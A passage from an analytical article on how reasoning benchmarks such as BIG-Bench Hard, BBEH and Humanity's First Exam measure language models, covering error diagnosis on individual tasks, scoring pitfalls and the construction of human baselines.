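| 14% | calendars and tracking swapped objects | mostly in the largest models |

These groups are plausible, and they cut across the usual division of BBH into algorithmic and language tasks. The argument that the general factor is an illusion is less convincing. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left out size, the analysis still produced three main factors, with shares of 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve, rather than the information about size, seems to have split up the dominant factor. Tasks also remained moderately correlated (0.48 on average) after Kearns removed the effect of size, so the models still differed in something that helps across many tasks.

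Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. Their predictions were better than an existing method's on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant, and most of it came from one task, Temporal Sequences.

The data are also limited because the leaderboard closed in March 2025 and counted the option a model rated most probable as its answer. Every question therefore got an answer, but the models could not write out their reasoning, which changes BBH scores a great deal. The three factors may look different in models that reason at length, and they cannot be assumed to apply to BBEH, whose tasks require other skills.

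A high BBH total is thus reasonable evidence that a model is broadly strong, but weak evidence that it has any particular skill. BBEH totals can mislead in the same way. o3-mini (high) has a micro average of 54.2 per cent, compared with 22.3 for GPT-4o. It is far more accurate on Object Counting (90.0 per cent compared with 6.5), but no better on the causal questions (both score 54.0) and worse on sarcasm (24.0 compared with 38.5).

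## Finding out why answers are wrong

A task score shows where a model does badly, but not why. In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama-3.3 70B had almost the same BBEH accuracy, but GPT-OSS gave a recognisable wrong answer to only 23 per cent of the questions, compared with 75 per cent for Llama. So a higher limit on reply length might help GPT-OSS a great deal but would hardly help Llama.

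A tester should begin by separating missing answers from wrong ones. BBEH's instructions ask the model to put its answer after the words "The answer is:", and the marking program looks for this phrase and three close variants. Reading a sample of the replies that contain none of these phrases shows whether the model never finished or gave its answer in another form.

The next step is to look for patterns in the wrong answers. This is easiest on formal tasks because, unlike with humour or sarcasm, a program can calculate the right answer and often the steps. Kazemi and colleagues did this for several BBEH tasks. Their main examples are the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini (high), which were leading models in early 2025. Newer models make far fewer errors on BBEH overall.

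### Giving up on a proof

BoardgameQA, the replacement for Logical Deduction, gives the model facts about a board game, rules for drawing conclusions from them and preferences between the rules. The model must decide whether a statement is proved, disproved or unknown. Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *BoardgameQA*, introduced the task with an example that runs roughly as follows:

- The frog has $81, the lion has $48 and the dog has $3.
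- Rule 1: if the frog has more money than the lion and the dog combined, it builds a power plant near the cat's fields.
- Rule 2: an animal that attacks the cat's fields does not build a power plant there.
- Rule 2 takes precedence over Rule 1.

The question is whether the frog builds the power plant. The lion and the dog have $51 between them, so Rule 1 applies. Rule 2 would override Rule 1 and disprove the statement if the frog attacked the fields, but nothing shows that it does, so the statement is proved. If the frog had only $50 and attacked nobody, neither rule would apply and the answer would be "unknown".

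BBEH's questions need six to eight steps of this kind. A third of the answers are "unknown", so a constant answer, the baseline used in *ReSyn*, would score about 33 per cent. Most of the models chose "unknown" far too often:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | "Unknown" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.5 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 29.5 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 41.0 | 82.4 |
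| DeepSeek R1 | 75.5 | 39.7 |
| o3-mini (high) | 53.0 | 65.5 |

The last column covers only replies that contained one of the three labels. If nearly all of GPT-4o's replies contained one, at least 49 per cent of its answers were "unknown" when they should not have been, which is more than four-fifths of its errors. The same calculation for o3-mini gives at least two-thirds of its errors. R1 chose "unknown" only slightly too often and was by far the most accurate.

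Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to search the facts and rules for a proof that exists. The pattern rules out random guessing among the three labels, but a model can also answer "unknown" for reasons other than a failed search. Some steps need outside knowledge. For example, one fact may place the dog in Montreal while the rule mentions Canada. A model that misses this connection will find no proof, and neither will one that misunderstands the preferences or stops because its reply is getting long. A failed search can also produce a different error. If the frog did attack the fields and the model overlooked it, the model would answer "proved" instead of "disproved".

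The program that generates the questions can help separate these causes, because it controls the number of steps, the share of conflicts and the amount of missing knowledge independently. In 2023, Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse as conflicts became more common. Missing knowledge hurt the smaller models but made little difference to the larger ones. The same comparison on a newer model would show which factor increases its "unknown" answers.

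In 2023, models sometimes showed the opposite bias. One version of Google's PaLM, tuned on worked proofs, correctly answered "unknown" to 268 of about 333 such questions when proofs took one step, but to only two when they took two. On most of the rest, it produced a proof where none existed. Another version applied a rule about a basketball to a football, and missed that a ball with a radius of 29 inches cannot fit in a box about 26 inches wide. The bias towards "unknown" therefore comes from the 2025 models and their prompts rather than from the task. BBEH's prompt states that a rule applies only if all its conditions can be proved, which may encourage caution.

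### Finding the first mistake

BBEH's bracket task gives the model somebody else's attempt to close a string of brackets and asks for the number of the first wrong step, if there is one. The attempt keeps a list of the brackets that are still open. Here is a short example for the string `( [ ] {`:

| Step | Attempt | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read `(` | `(` | `(` |
| 2. Read `[` | `( [` | `( [` |
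| 3. Read `]` | `( [` | `(` |
| 4. Read `{` | `( [ {` | `( {` |
| 5. Close what is open | `} ] )` | `} )` |

The first mistake is in step 3, which should have removed the square bracket from the list. Steps 4 and 5 follow correctly from step 3, but they carry the mistake forward.

Kazemi and colleagues examined the cases in which an attempt contained a mistake but the model picked the wrong step as the first mistake. The chosen step came after the true first mistake in 98.7 per cent of these cases for o3-mini, 96.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 100 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In these cases, the models usually missed the first mistake and rarely marked an earlier, correct step as wrong.

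Some of this pattern would appear even with random choices. Attempts at the bracket task average about 25 steps. If the first mistake is in step 5, 20 of the 24 wrong choices come later, so a random wrong choice would be too late 83 per cent of the time. How much of the 98.7 per cent this explains depends on where the mistakes are. A late choice may also mean that the model detected the mistake only when it became visible, as with the extra bracket in step 5 above. The figures also omit the clearest failures, which are the replies that found no mistake at all.

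The attempts come from BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset, which covers five tasks that are also in BBH: word sorting, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic and brackets. For the first four, at least three people without special training checked each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the checking for brackets.

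The dataset shows that a wrong answer is a poor guide to whether the reasoning contains a mistake. Of the 986 bracket solutions, 650 contain a mistake but only 504 end in a wrong answer, so at least 146 reached the right answer despite a mistake. In multistep arithmetic, 255 of the 300 solutions have a wrong answer but only 238 have a marked mistake, so at least 17 have a wrong answer and no marked mistake.

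GPT-4, the best of the five models tested in 2023, correctly located the first mistake, or recognised that there was none, in 39.8 per cent of cases when given the whole solution at once and in 52.9 per cent when asked about one step at a time. BBEH presents whole solutions, which may account for part of its difficulty. However, checking each step separately also led models to report mistakes more often in solutions that had none, probably because each check gave them another chance to do so.

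Tyen and colleagues then tested whether PaLM 2 could repair its solutions if told where the first mistake was. The model rewrote that step and continued from there. This corrected 44 per cent of the wrong answers on tracking and 18 per cent on brackets, compared with 20 and 5 per cent when it rewrote a random step. Being told the location helped, but most wrong answers on every task were still wrong after the repair, so finding the mistake was not the only obstacle.

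Newer models are much better at finding mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested several models from 2025 on the same dataset. The table shows how often each one located the first mistake, with GPT-4 for comparison.

| Model | Brackets | Word sorting | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
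| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 15.2 | 2.8 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 38.1 | 50.8 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 64.3 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 |

The two Qwen models are the same size, but only the Thinking version is a reasoning model. It does far better on brackets and word sorting and about the same on arithmetic and tracking, so long reasoning seems to help more with some kinds of checking than with others. o3's 88.7 per cent on brackets is not directly comparable with o3-mini's 55.0 on BBEH, because BBEH uses only 200 of the bracket solutions.

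### Following the wrong swaps

Poor reasoning and a lack of space are easy to confuse as causes of wrong answers on Shuffled Objects. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the BBH version as having as many swaps as people, so at most seven. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered all of those questions correctly. The BBEH version adds many swaps that undo each other. Some questions also give a swap a label, such as "Action 1", and later use only the label when the swap is repeated. Gemini's accuracy fell to 9 per cent on this version, although its perfect score on the old one shows that it could apply a swap correctly.

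Some models made the mistake mentioned earlier of considering only the swaps that involve the person the question asks about. Suppose A has object a, B has b and C has c. A and B swap, then B and C swap. C ends up with a, but a model that ignores the first swap will answer b.

The solver can find the answer by following one object backwards, but not by following one person forwards. C received the final object from B, who had received it from A, so it must be object a. This method requires remembering only one name at a time.

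Cancelling swaps also saves work. If the same two people swap twice in a row, the second swap undoes the first, so the solver can cross out both. This may bring another matching pair together. If A and B swap, C and D swap twice, and then A and B swap again, crossing out the C–D swaps leaves the two A–B swaps next to each other, so they cancel too.

Suppose a question has seven dancers and 200 swaps, 190 of which cancel out. Listing every dancer's partner after each swap takes 1,400 entries, but listing them for just the ten remaining swaps takes 70.

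Gemini reached the token limit on 25 per cent of the questions, but this explains only a small part of its low score. If all the unfinished replies counted as wrong, its accuracy on the rest was 12 per cent, slightly below the 14 per cent or so expected from guessing among seven partners. Even if it had answered every unfinished question correctly, it would have scored only 34 per cent overall.

This calculation does not show what went wrong in the finished replies. The model may have ignored relevant swaps, made a slip in a long list or forgotten what a named action meant. A program could compare the model's list with the correct one after every swap and record where they first differ. Mistakes concentrated at the named actions would suggest that the model forgot what they meant, while mistakes spread evenly through the list would suggest occasional slips.

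### Reasoning backwards on a map

BBEH's Spatial Reasoning task describes a walk across a map with a different object at each point. Most questions can be answered by following the moves in order. In the others, the walk jumps to an unidentified point, and the solver has to work out where it is from something that appears later. A much smaller puzzle of this kind might read:

> You start at a cat, go one step up to a football and one step right to a bottle of shampoo. You then jump to an unknown point and find a bear. One step up from the bear, you see the shampoo again. You return to the bear and go one step left. What do you find?

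There is only one bottle of shampoo, so the bear must be directly below it. One step left of the bear is the point below the football, where the walk began, so the answer is the cat.

o3-mini solved 58.8 per cent of the forward questions and 19.2 per cent of the backward ones. R1 solved 48.6 and 3.8 per cent. Together with the models' overall scores, these figures imply that there were 52 backward questions, of which o3-mini solved ten and R1 two. Gaps of about 40 points are too large to put down to chance, even with so few questions.

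The forward scores show that both models could often track a position on a map. But the backward questions also contain several paths and more to remember, so backward reasoning may not account for the whole gap. A tester could isolate its effect by writing two versions of each backward question, with the same moves, and giving the jump's landing point in only one. If accuracy on the versions with the landing point rose to the level of the forward questions, the backward step would be the main cause of the gap.

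### Missing information that does not matter

In Object Properties, the model tracks a person's possessions, with their colours, sizes, smells and other properties, as the collection changes several times. In one change, which is a trick, the owner loses one of the blue objects and the question doesn't specify which, but the final count is the same whichever it was.

Suppose somebody owns a small blue jar, a small blue cup and a large red vase, and loses one of the blue objects. One small object is left, whether the jar or the cup is gone. If the cup had been large, we couldn't tell how many small objects were left.

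GPT-4o labelled the problem unsolvable in 96.5 per cent of these cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 93.5 per cent and o3-mini in 8 per cent. The two general-purpose models detected that something was missing but did not work out whether it affected the count, which they could have done by checking each possible loss separately.

They might still have miscounted without the trick. They scored 0.0 and 1.5 per cent on the whole task, and when a model stops at the lost object, its answer may not show whether it would have counted the rest correctly. Running the same questions with the lost object identified would test this. o3-mini got 43.5 per cent of all questions wrong, and declaring the problem unsolvable can account for at most 8 of those percentage points, so most of its errors must have another cause.

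A fair test of this weakness also needs questions that really are unsolvable. Without them, a model that always produces a number will look better than one that correctly identifies unsolvable questions.

When a model gives a wrong number, the direction of the error can suggest the cause. In Object Counting, the distractors include similar items that belong to other people. On questions asking for a total, Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer was too high in 50.5 per cent of cases and too low in 38.5 per cent, while GPT-4o's was too high in 17.5 per cent and too low in 66.5 per cent. Gemini may have included other people's belongings more often, and GPT-4o may have skipped more items. But a mistake in addition could also make the total too high or too low, so a tester would need to compare the items each model listed with the correct ones.

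### Partly correct answers

A question that requires several correct answers can hide partial success. On the calendar task, Temporal Sequences, o3-mini got both the length of the meeting and the number of possible times right on 68.5 per cent of the questions. It got the length wrong on 22 per cent and only the number of times wrong on the other 9.5 per cent. When it got the length right, it also got the number of times right in about 88 per cent of cases.

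Giving credit for the length alone would raise Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 0.5 to just 5 per cent, so strict scoring cannot explain its very low result. The model may have misread the calendars, overlooked a condition such as a lunch break or made a mistake when comparing the free times. The partial score does not distinguish between these errors.

Partial results can also show whether errors build up over a long chain of reasoning. In Web of Lies, a model must work out which people in a chain of statements tell the truth. In most BBEH questions for this task, the truthfulness of some people cannot be determined. For example, if Ana and Ben each say the other is truthful, then either both are truthful or both are lying. If Cem says so, Cem must be truthful, even though Ana's and Ben's honesty remains unknown.

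Kazemi and colleagues compared answers about the last person in the chain with answers about someone earlier. If errors accumulate along the chain, questions about the last person should be harder. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 27.5 per cent on the last person and 30 on the earlier one, o3-mini scored 41.2 per cent on both, and GPT-4o scored 25 per cent on the last person and 19.4 on the earlier one. Kazemi and colleagues see accumulation in Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, but the difference for Gemini is small, o3-mini shows none, and the comparison uses only 160 questions.

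The undeterminable people seem to matter more. o3-mini scored 28.8 per cent on these 160 questions and 100 per cent on 40 from an earlier version of the task, which had no such people. The earlier version was already public, so familiarity with it may also have raised the second score.

### Testing an explanation

Reading a model's reasoning can suggest why it failed, but the same mistake may have several explanations. In BBEH's Multistep Arithmetic, a question can put several operators in a row, and the solver applies each in turn with the same second number. For example, `4 + × 5` means `(4 + 5) × 5`, or 45. Kazemi and colleagues report that o3-mini explained this rule correctly but forgot the final subtraction when it evaluated `1 × >< − 6`, where `><` is an invented operator. Its working was `(1 × −6) >< −6`, so it may instead have read the minus sign as part of the number. If so, clearer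 notation would fix the problem, but a reminder to apply every operator would not.

Changing one feature of a question at a time gives stronger evidence. The questions in Geometric Shapes vary two features of the drawings independently. Breaking many of the lines into shorter pieces, rather than only a few, lowered o3-mini's score from 58 to 47 per cent. Forming the shapes from crossing lines lowered it much more, from 72 to 33 per cent.

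A tester can also change the model's own reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues took problems that nine openly available reasoning models had all solved, including 326 from five BBH tasks. They cut off each model's reasoning at five points, altered it, and had the model continue eight times from each point. Some alterations added a wrong step or an invented fact, and others added random characters or irrelevant text.

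The models generally recovered and reached the right answer, although early alterations did more damage. A wrong step in the reasoning is therefore not necessarily the cause of a wrong answer, at least on problems that the model can normally solve. Models may recover less often on questions as hard as BBEH's.

Recovering from irrelevant text or a false step could also make the reasoning more than three times as long. A model that tries to correct a mistake may therefore reach its token limit before it answers, so a reasoning error can cause a missing answer. Rerunning the unfinished questions with a higher limit would show how many the model can still get right.

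## Comparing models with people

A model's wrong answer shows that the model does worse than people only if people would have answered correctly. BBH has a human score for every task, because Suzgun and colleagues dropped the tasks that lacked one. BBEH has no human score for the whole suite, and some of its questions would take a person most of an hour.

### The average rater and the best one

The average human rater scored 68 per cent on BBH, so a model can beat that rater while missing nearly a third of the questions. On Multistep Arithmetic the average was only 10 per cent. Most adults know how to add and multiply, so the low score probably reflects slips in long calculations, or people giving up, more than a lack of skill.

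With chain-of-thought prompting, text-davinci-003 scored 48 per cent on that task, far above the average rater. But an average can be much lower than a competent person's score. If one person in ten worked carefully and got everything right, and the other nine got everything wrong, their average would be 10 per cent. The model would have beaten nine of the ten people but still missed about half the questions that a careful person can answer.

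The best rater's score is a more demanding standard, but it depends on how many people took part. Suppose every rater would score 68 per cent in the long run and each answers 25 questions. By luck alone, the best of ten raters would score about 82 per cent on average, and the best of a hundred about 90. The best scores on 23 tasks may also come from 23 different people, so a model that scores below the average of those scores may still do at least as well across the suite as any one of them.

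BBH selected tasks by comparing the best reported model with the average human rater. That makes sense for finding tasks that are hard for models, but it is a weak basis for claiming that models have overtaken people, because a model can beat the average rater and still do worse than the best raters.

A fair comparison also gives people aids similar to the model's. Text-davinci-003 beat the human raters on 18 of the 23 tasks using Chain of Code, which let it run code, so the people would have needed a computer too.

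### What a human baseline has to record

Readers can't tell from an average alone whose ability it describes. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), a paper on how to compare models with human populations, reports this problem with ReliabilityBench, a test that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024. Its questions cover simple sums, rearranged words, geography, science and reworking given information. The 189 people who took it were aged 19 to 78 and lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and 64 per cent were women.

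That is more than many benchmarks disclose. But the dataset contains no information about individual participants, so the researchers could not form separate reference groups and used the data only for calibration. Even a simple correction is impossible, because estimating the score of a population that is half female requires separate averages for women and men.

With individual records, a tester could report how many people a model beats, which is usually what readers want to know. The tester could also see whether a low average comes from everybody finding the task hard or from a few people clicking through without reading. Those two explanations would lead to very different conclusions about a model that scores 48 per cent on Multistep Arithmetic.

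People should also see the same instructions and answer options as the model, and the report should state how long they had, what resources they could use and whether they had an incentive to do well. Matching conditions is especially hard for suites as long as BBH. A model answers all 6,511 questions, but a person might manage a few dozen in a sitting, so the human score has to combine many people's answers.

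### BBEH has no human score for the suite

The best general-purpose model scored 23.9 per cent on BBEH in early 2025, which shows that the questions were hard for models. Kazemi and colleagues report no human score for the benchmark as a whole, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

People might well have done worse on some tasks. In one question from Buggy Tables, the solver has to repair a table with 30 rows and 18 columns, then compare the average minutes spent on coding and on exercise on days with more than two meetings. Somebody with a spreadsheet could do this in a few minutes, but with only a pencil it would be slow, and one misplaced value could make the answer wrong.

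The arithmetic task, which chains invented operators together, is even harder for people. The average rater scored 10 per cent on BBH's ordinary sums, so an unaided rater could easily score close to zero on this task.

The way the pronoun task, Disambiguation QA, was written gives some indication of how often people disagree. Ten of the paper's authors wrote its 120 questions, a second person checked each answer, and a third helped to settle disagreements. They changed 25 questions, about one in five. In one ambiguous example, John sees a deer and its fawn while walking through a forest, and the next sentence is "It was beautiful." The options are the deer, the fawn, the walk and "ambiguous".

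The checkers' first answers would have made a small human baseline, but it would have overstated how well other people would do, because the checkers had written other questions for the same task. GPT-4o scored 51.7 per cent on the finished questions and o3-mini (high) scored 58.3 per cent. If independent readers would also miss many of these questions, those scores are not as bad as they look.

### When the right answer is a vote

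In BBEH's Causal Understanding task, 142 of the 200 questions ask the model to predict what people would say. These questions use stories from MoCa, an earlier dataset for comparing models' causal and moral judgements with people's. For MoCa, 25 people read short stories from cognitive science papers and answered yes or no when asked whether a particular person or event had caused the outcome.

Kazemi and colleagues added a third answer, "Ambiguous", for questions where the shares of yes and no votes differed by at most 20 percentage points. With 25 voters, a 15–10 split is ambiguous and a 16–9 split is not, so one person changing their mind can change which answer is counted as correct. The final set has 48 questions with the answer "Yes", 49 with "No" and 45 with "Ambiguous".

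A panel of 25 is small for deciding whether a story is ambiguous. If people were evenly divided about a story, a random panel of 25 would produce an ambiguous split only 77 per cent of the time. If people leaned 60 to 40 towards yes, the stored answer would be "Ambiguous" about 56 per cent of the time and "Yes" nearly all the rest. Under the prompt's instructions, a model should answer "Ambiguous" if people would split roughly 50–50, so a model that correctly predicted a 60–40 split could reasonably answer "Yes" and lose the point.

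Gemini 2.0 Flash did badly on these cases:

| Stored answer | Questions | Gemini's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48 | 10 |
| No | 49 | 24 |
| Ambiguous | 45 | 44 |

Overall, the model got 45 per cent right, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. It overused the answer "ambiguous" on BBH's pronoun questions, but it evidently did not favour that answer in general.

The one ambiguous story Gemini got right appears to be about a motion detector that goes off if at least one person appears. A boss tells Suzy and Billy that they must arrive at exactly nine o'clock, and both do. Asked whether Billy set off the detector, fifteen people said yes and ten said no. Gemini answered "Ambiguous" because the detector would have gone off without Billy, so nobody could say definitively that he was the cause. This argument is about causation and does not predict how people would divide, which was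 the question.

#### Alice, Zoe and the company's rules

People's judgements about causes also depend on who broke a rule. In one story, Alice and Zoe share access to their company's central computer. Nobody knows that if two people log in at the same time, the computer deletes some spam emails that contain dangerous viruses. The company wants someone free to answer the phone, so only Alice may log in during the morning and only Zoe in the afternoon. One day Zoe breaks the rule by logging in at 9 am, at the same time as Alice, and the computer deletes the emails. Did Alice cause the deletion?

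The two women contributed equally in a physical sense, since the emails would not have been deleted if either had stayed away. But Kazemi and colleagues explain, citing several psychological studies, that people more readily call something a cause when it is unusual or breaks a rule. In this case, people tend to pick out Zoe and say that Alice was not the cause. Gemini answered that Alice was the cause, because her login combined with Zoe's to delete the emails.

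Kazemi and colleagues discuss this example as a failure, but the expected answer they print with the question is "Yes", which matches Gemini's reply. Either the printed answer is a mistake, or most of the 25 voters did blame Alice and Gemini was right.

A story about a student called Granger shows the same pattern more clearly. Everyone else in his group cheats in a biology exam, but he refuses. Only 20 people can get an A, and Granger gets the last one. The next student, who would otherwise have had it, gets a B and loses a place at medical school. Gemini answered that Granger caused her failure, but the stored answer is that he did not, presumably because he was the one behaving properly.

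#### How well would a person do?

The votes also allow a rough estimate of how a person would score. A voter who gave their own opinion on every story would fail all 45 ambiguous questions, because voters had no option to call a story ambiguous. On each of the other 97 stories, at least 16 of the 25 voters agreed with the stored answer, so the average voter would get at least 64 per cent of these right. The average voter would therefore score between 44 and 68 per cent on all 142 questions.

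Gemini's 45 per cent is at the bottom of this range. On the 97 clear stories it scored 65 per cent, barely above the lowest possible score for the average voter. Since some stories must have produced larger majorities than 16 to 9, the average voter probably did better than Gemini. This is some evidence that a leading model of early 2025 did worse than people on part of BBEH, but the gap is much smaller than the difference between 45 and 100 per cent, because nobody answering from personal opinion could have come close to 100.

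The task's other 58 questions depend on definitions, so a popular answer can be wrong. A necessary cause is one without which the event would not have happened, and a sufficient cause is enough to bring it about. In one question, Alice and Bob both order Carol to fire at a window, and she shatters it. Alice's orders take priority over Bob's, and Carol would not have fired without an order. In the earlier dataset that this question comes from, the answer given was that Alice was a necessary cause, which is wrong because Carol would have fired on Bob's order alone.

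Three experts in causal reasoning reviewed these questions and made small changes to remove such errors and ambiguities, which altered six of the 58 answers. Gemini scored 71 per cent on the corrected set, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It missed 11 of the 28 questions about sufficient causes and 6 of the 30 about necessary ones. When it was wrong, it had usually recalled the definitions correctly but then misread a link in the story or drew a conclusion that did not follow. Ordinary people might get the same questions wrong, given that some of the dataset's answers needed correcting.

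### Jokes, sarcasm and sums

Reasoning models had made spectacular progress on mathematics by early 2025. On AIME 2024, an edition of the American mathematics competition, GPT-4o scored 13.4 per cent and o3-mini (high) 87.3. BBEH shows that the advantage did not extend to everything:

| BBEH task | GPT-4o (%) | o3-mini (high) (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARC Triples (sarcasm) | 38.5 | 24.0 | −14.5 |
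| New Yorker captions (humour) | 23.0 | 16.0 | −7.0 |
| Causal Understanding | 54.0 | 54.0 | 0 |
| SportQA | 25.0 | 26.5 | +1.5 |
| Disambiguation QA | 51.7 | 58.3 | +6.6 |
| Movie Recommendation | 61.0 | 84.0 | +23.0 |
| Buggy Tables | 0.5 | 59.5 | +59.0 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 5.5 | 73.0 | +67.5 |
| Temporal Sequences | 0.0 | 68.5 | +68.5 |
| Object Counting | 6.5 | 90.0 | +83.5 |

Kazemi and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gained most on formal problems and made limited progress on "softer" skills such as common sense, humour and causal judgement. The table broadly supports this, with two exceptions. o3-mini gained a lot on Movie Recommendation, which tests a softer skill, and only 1.5 points on the puzzles about unfamiliar languages, which call for systematic inference.

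The evidence for the loss on sarcasm is stronger than for the loss on captions. Each task has 200 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about four or five points, assuming the models' errors are independent. The sarcasm gap is about three times that, while the caption gap could be due to chance. DeepSeek R1, the other leading reasoning model in the comparison, also scored below GPT-4o on both tasks, with 28.5 and 20.0 per cent. But the models may differ in size and training data as well as in how long they reason, so the scores don't show that reasoning itself makes models worse at these tasks.

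The sarcasm task joins three questions into one, so its scores understate how well models judge single comments. If errors are independent, GPT-4o's 38.5 per cent corresponds to about 73 per cent on single comments and o3-mini's 24 per cent to about 62 per cent, both above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The caption and sarcasm tasks don't have correct answers in the way arithmetic problems do. The caption task asks which of ten captions is funniest, drawing on a large collection of readers' preferences. The models receive only a written description of the cartoon, whereas readers presumably saw the drawing. The sarcasm task uses Reddit comments labelled by their writers, so a reader who finds a comment sincere can be marked wrong because its writer meant it sarcastically.

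A score of 23 per cent on captions may therefore reflect a poor sense of humour, a description that left out the funny part or a crowd whose favourites nobody could predict. Giving individual people the same written descriptions and the same ten captions would separate these explanations. GPT-4o would be close to human level at this task if they scored 30 per cent, and far behind if they scored 80.

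### Simple questions in late 2026

Formal text puzzles no longer provide much evidence that people are ahead of models. In 2025, o3-mini answered all 40 questions from an older version of the truth-teller puzzle, and Gemma 4 31B has since averaged more than 70 per cent across BBEH. Researchers have started looking at very easy questions to find ones that people can answer and leading models can't.

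Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of tasks that most people can complete, on 24 November 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe it as a measure of the "reliability floor", or how consistently a model solves such tasks. They contrast models' elementary mistakes with achievements such as a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, the collection of expert questions.

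The exam has 544 questions, called prompts, of which 316 include an image and 228 are text only. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original, called the seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

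#### How the questions got in

Kelly and colleagues started with widely shared social media posts about models' silly mistakes. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and used it to identify 23 abilities, 20 of which appear in the final exam. Then they wrote new seeds, each meant to test a single ability.

In May and June 2026, models from a panel of five (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) also attempted each candidate seed four times. A seed stayed only if at least one model made at least one mistake. This filter is much weaker than BBH's. If all five models were right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, 46 per cent of candidates would pass because of a random error in at least one of the 20 attempts.

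Finally, reviewers had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could solve it with common sense or ordinary perception, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd, which the researchers call "shock value". 321 seeds met all the requirements. Because they were selected for striking failures, scores on them don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions in general.

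#### One correct answer or sixteen

The exam's central idea is to report several measures for the same model. The differences between them are large:

| Measure | What counts as success | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | a correct answer on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| family pass@4 | solving a family when allowed four attempts | 100% |
| family pass⁴ | four correct attempts out of four on all four prompts in a family | 80.5% to 92.4% |

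The top five models average 85.8 per cent on the strictest measure. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows the Family Reliability Gap, which ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models they tested.

According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on both the single-attempt measure (97.8 per cent) and the strictest measure (92.4 per cent). On the strictest measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 per cent, and the weakest model scored 18.6 per cent.

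Some drop in score is expected when a model must get every attempt right. If its attempts are independent, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time has about a 0.89 chance (0.97⁴) of answering one prompt correctly four times in a row. Completing a whole family requires 16 correct answers, and the chance of that is only about 0.61 (0.97¹⁶). The leading models did far better than they would have if their errors were random. Astra, at 97.8 per cent per attempt, would then have completed about 70 per cent of families, but it completed 92.4 per cent.

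Astra's errors must therefore cluster in a few families of tasks. It seems to be dependable on most of these tasks and unreliable on a few, which users could learn to avoid if somebody identified them. A model that made errors at random would be slightly unreliable on every task.

The clustering of errors also complicates a warning from Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, that a model with 96 to 98 per cent accuracy can fail most jobs with many steps. That follows if errors occur at random and nothing catches them. If errors cluster, a job containing only steps the model always gets right could run much longer, and one that includes a kind of step it often gets wrong could fail much sooner.

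The 100 per cent on family pass@4 also deserves some scepticism, because a model can succeed by luck in four attempts. Kelly and colleagues treat the figure as the ceiling of what a model can do, but a model that guesses at random between four mugs and five, one of which is right, will give the right number at least once in four attempts 94 per cent of the time. Part of the reliability gap may therefore be a gap in ability.

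#### The trouble is mostly with pictures

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in an image in 31 per cent of all errors, and miscounted separate objects in another 23 per cent. Letting models reason for longer helped much less on these tasks than on tasks using text and symbols.

Prompts with images make up 58 per cent of the exam, so they would account for 58 per cent of the errors if both kinds of prompt were equally hard. Per prompt, those with images led to about twice as many wrong answers as text-only ones, or more if some of the remaining errors also occurred on image prompts.

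BBH and BBEH do not test for this weakness. Both suites are entirely text, and even the cartoons are described in words, so a model could score 100 per cent on either and still be unable to count mugs. The exam, in turn, barely tests the skills needed for BBEH's softer tasks. Only two of its 136 families concern causes and hypothetical situations, and both new and old models may still misjudge whom people would blame for Zoe's login.

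#### Were the questions easy for people?

Faisal reports that at least three of four independent human raters answered every seed in the exam's final set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt. The best models scored 96 to 98 per cent, also on a single attempt.

The human score covers only the seeds, while the models' scores include the variations. Keeping only seeds that at least three raters had solved also raises the human average, and keeping only seeds that some model had missed lowers the models' scores, at least for the models on the panel. The leading models still scored higher than the human average.

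If the 90.8 per cent refers to the final seeds, all four raters were right on about 63 per cent of them, and exactly one was wrong on each of the others, perhaps after misreading the question or counting too quickly. Ordinary people evidently make mistakes on these questions at a noticeable rate.

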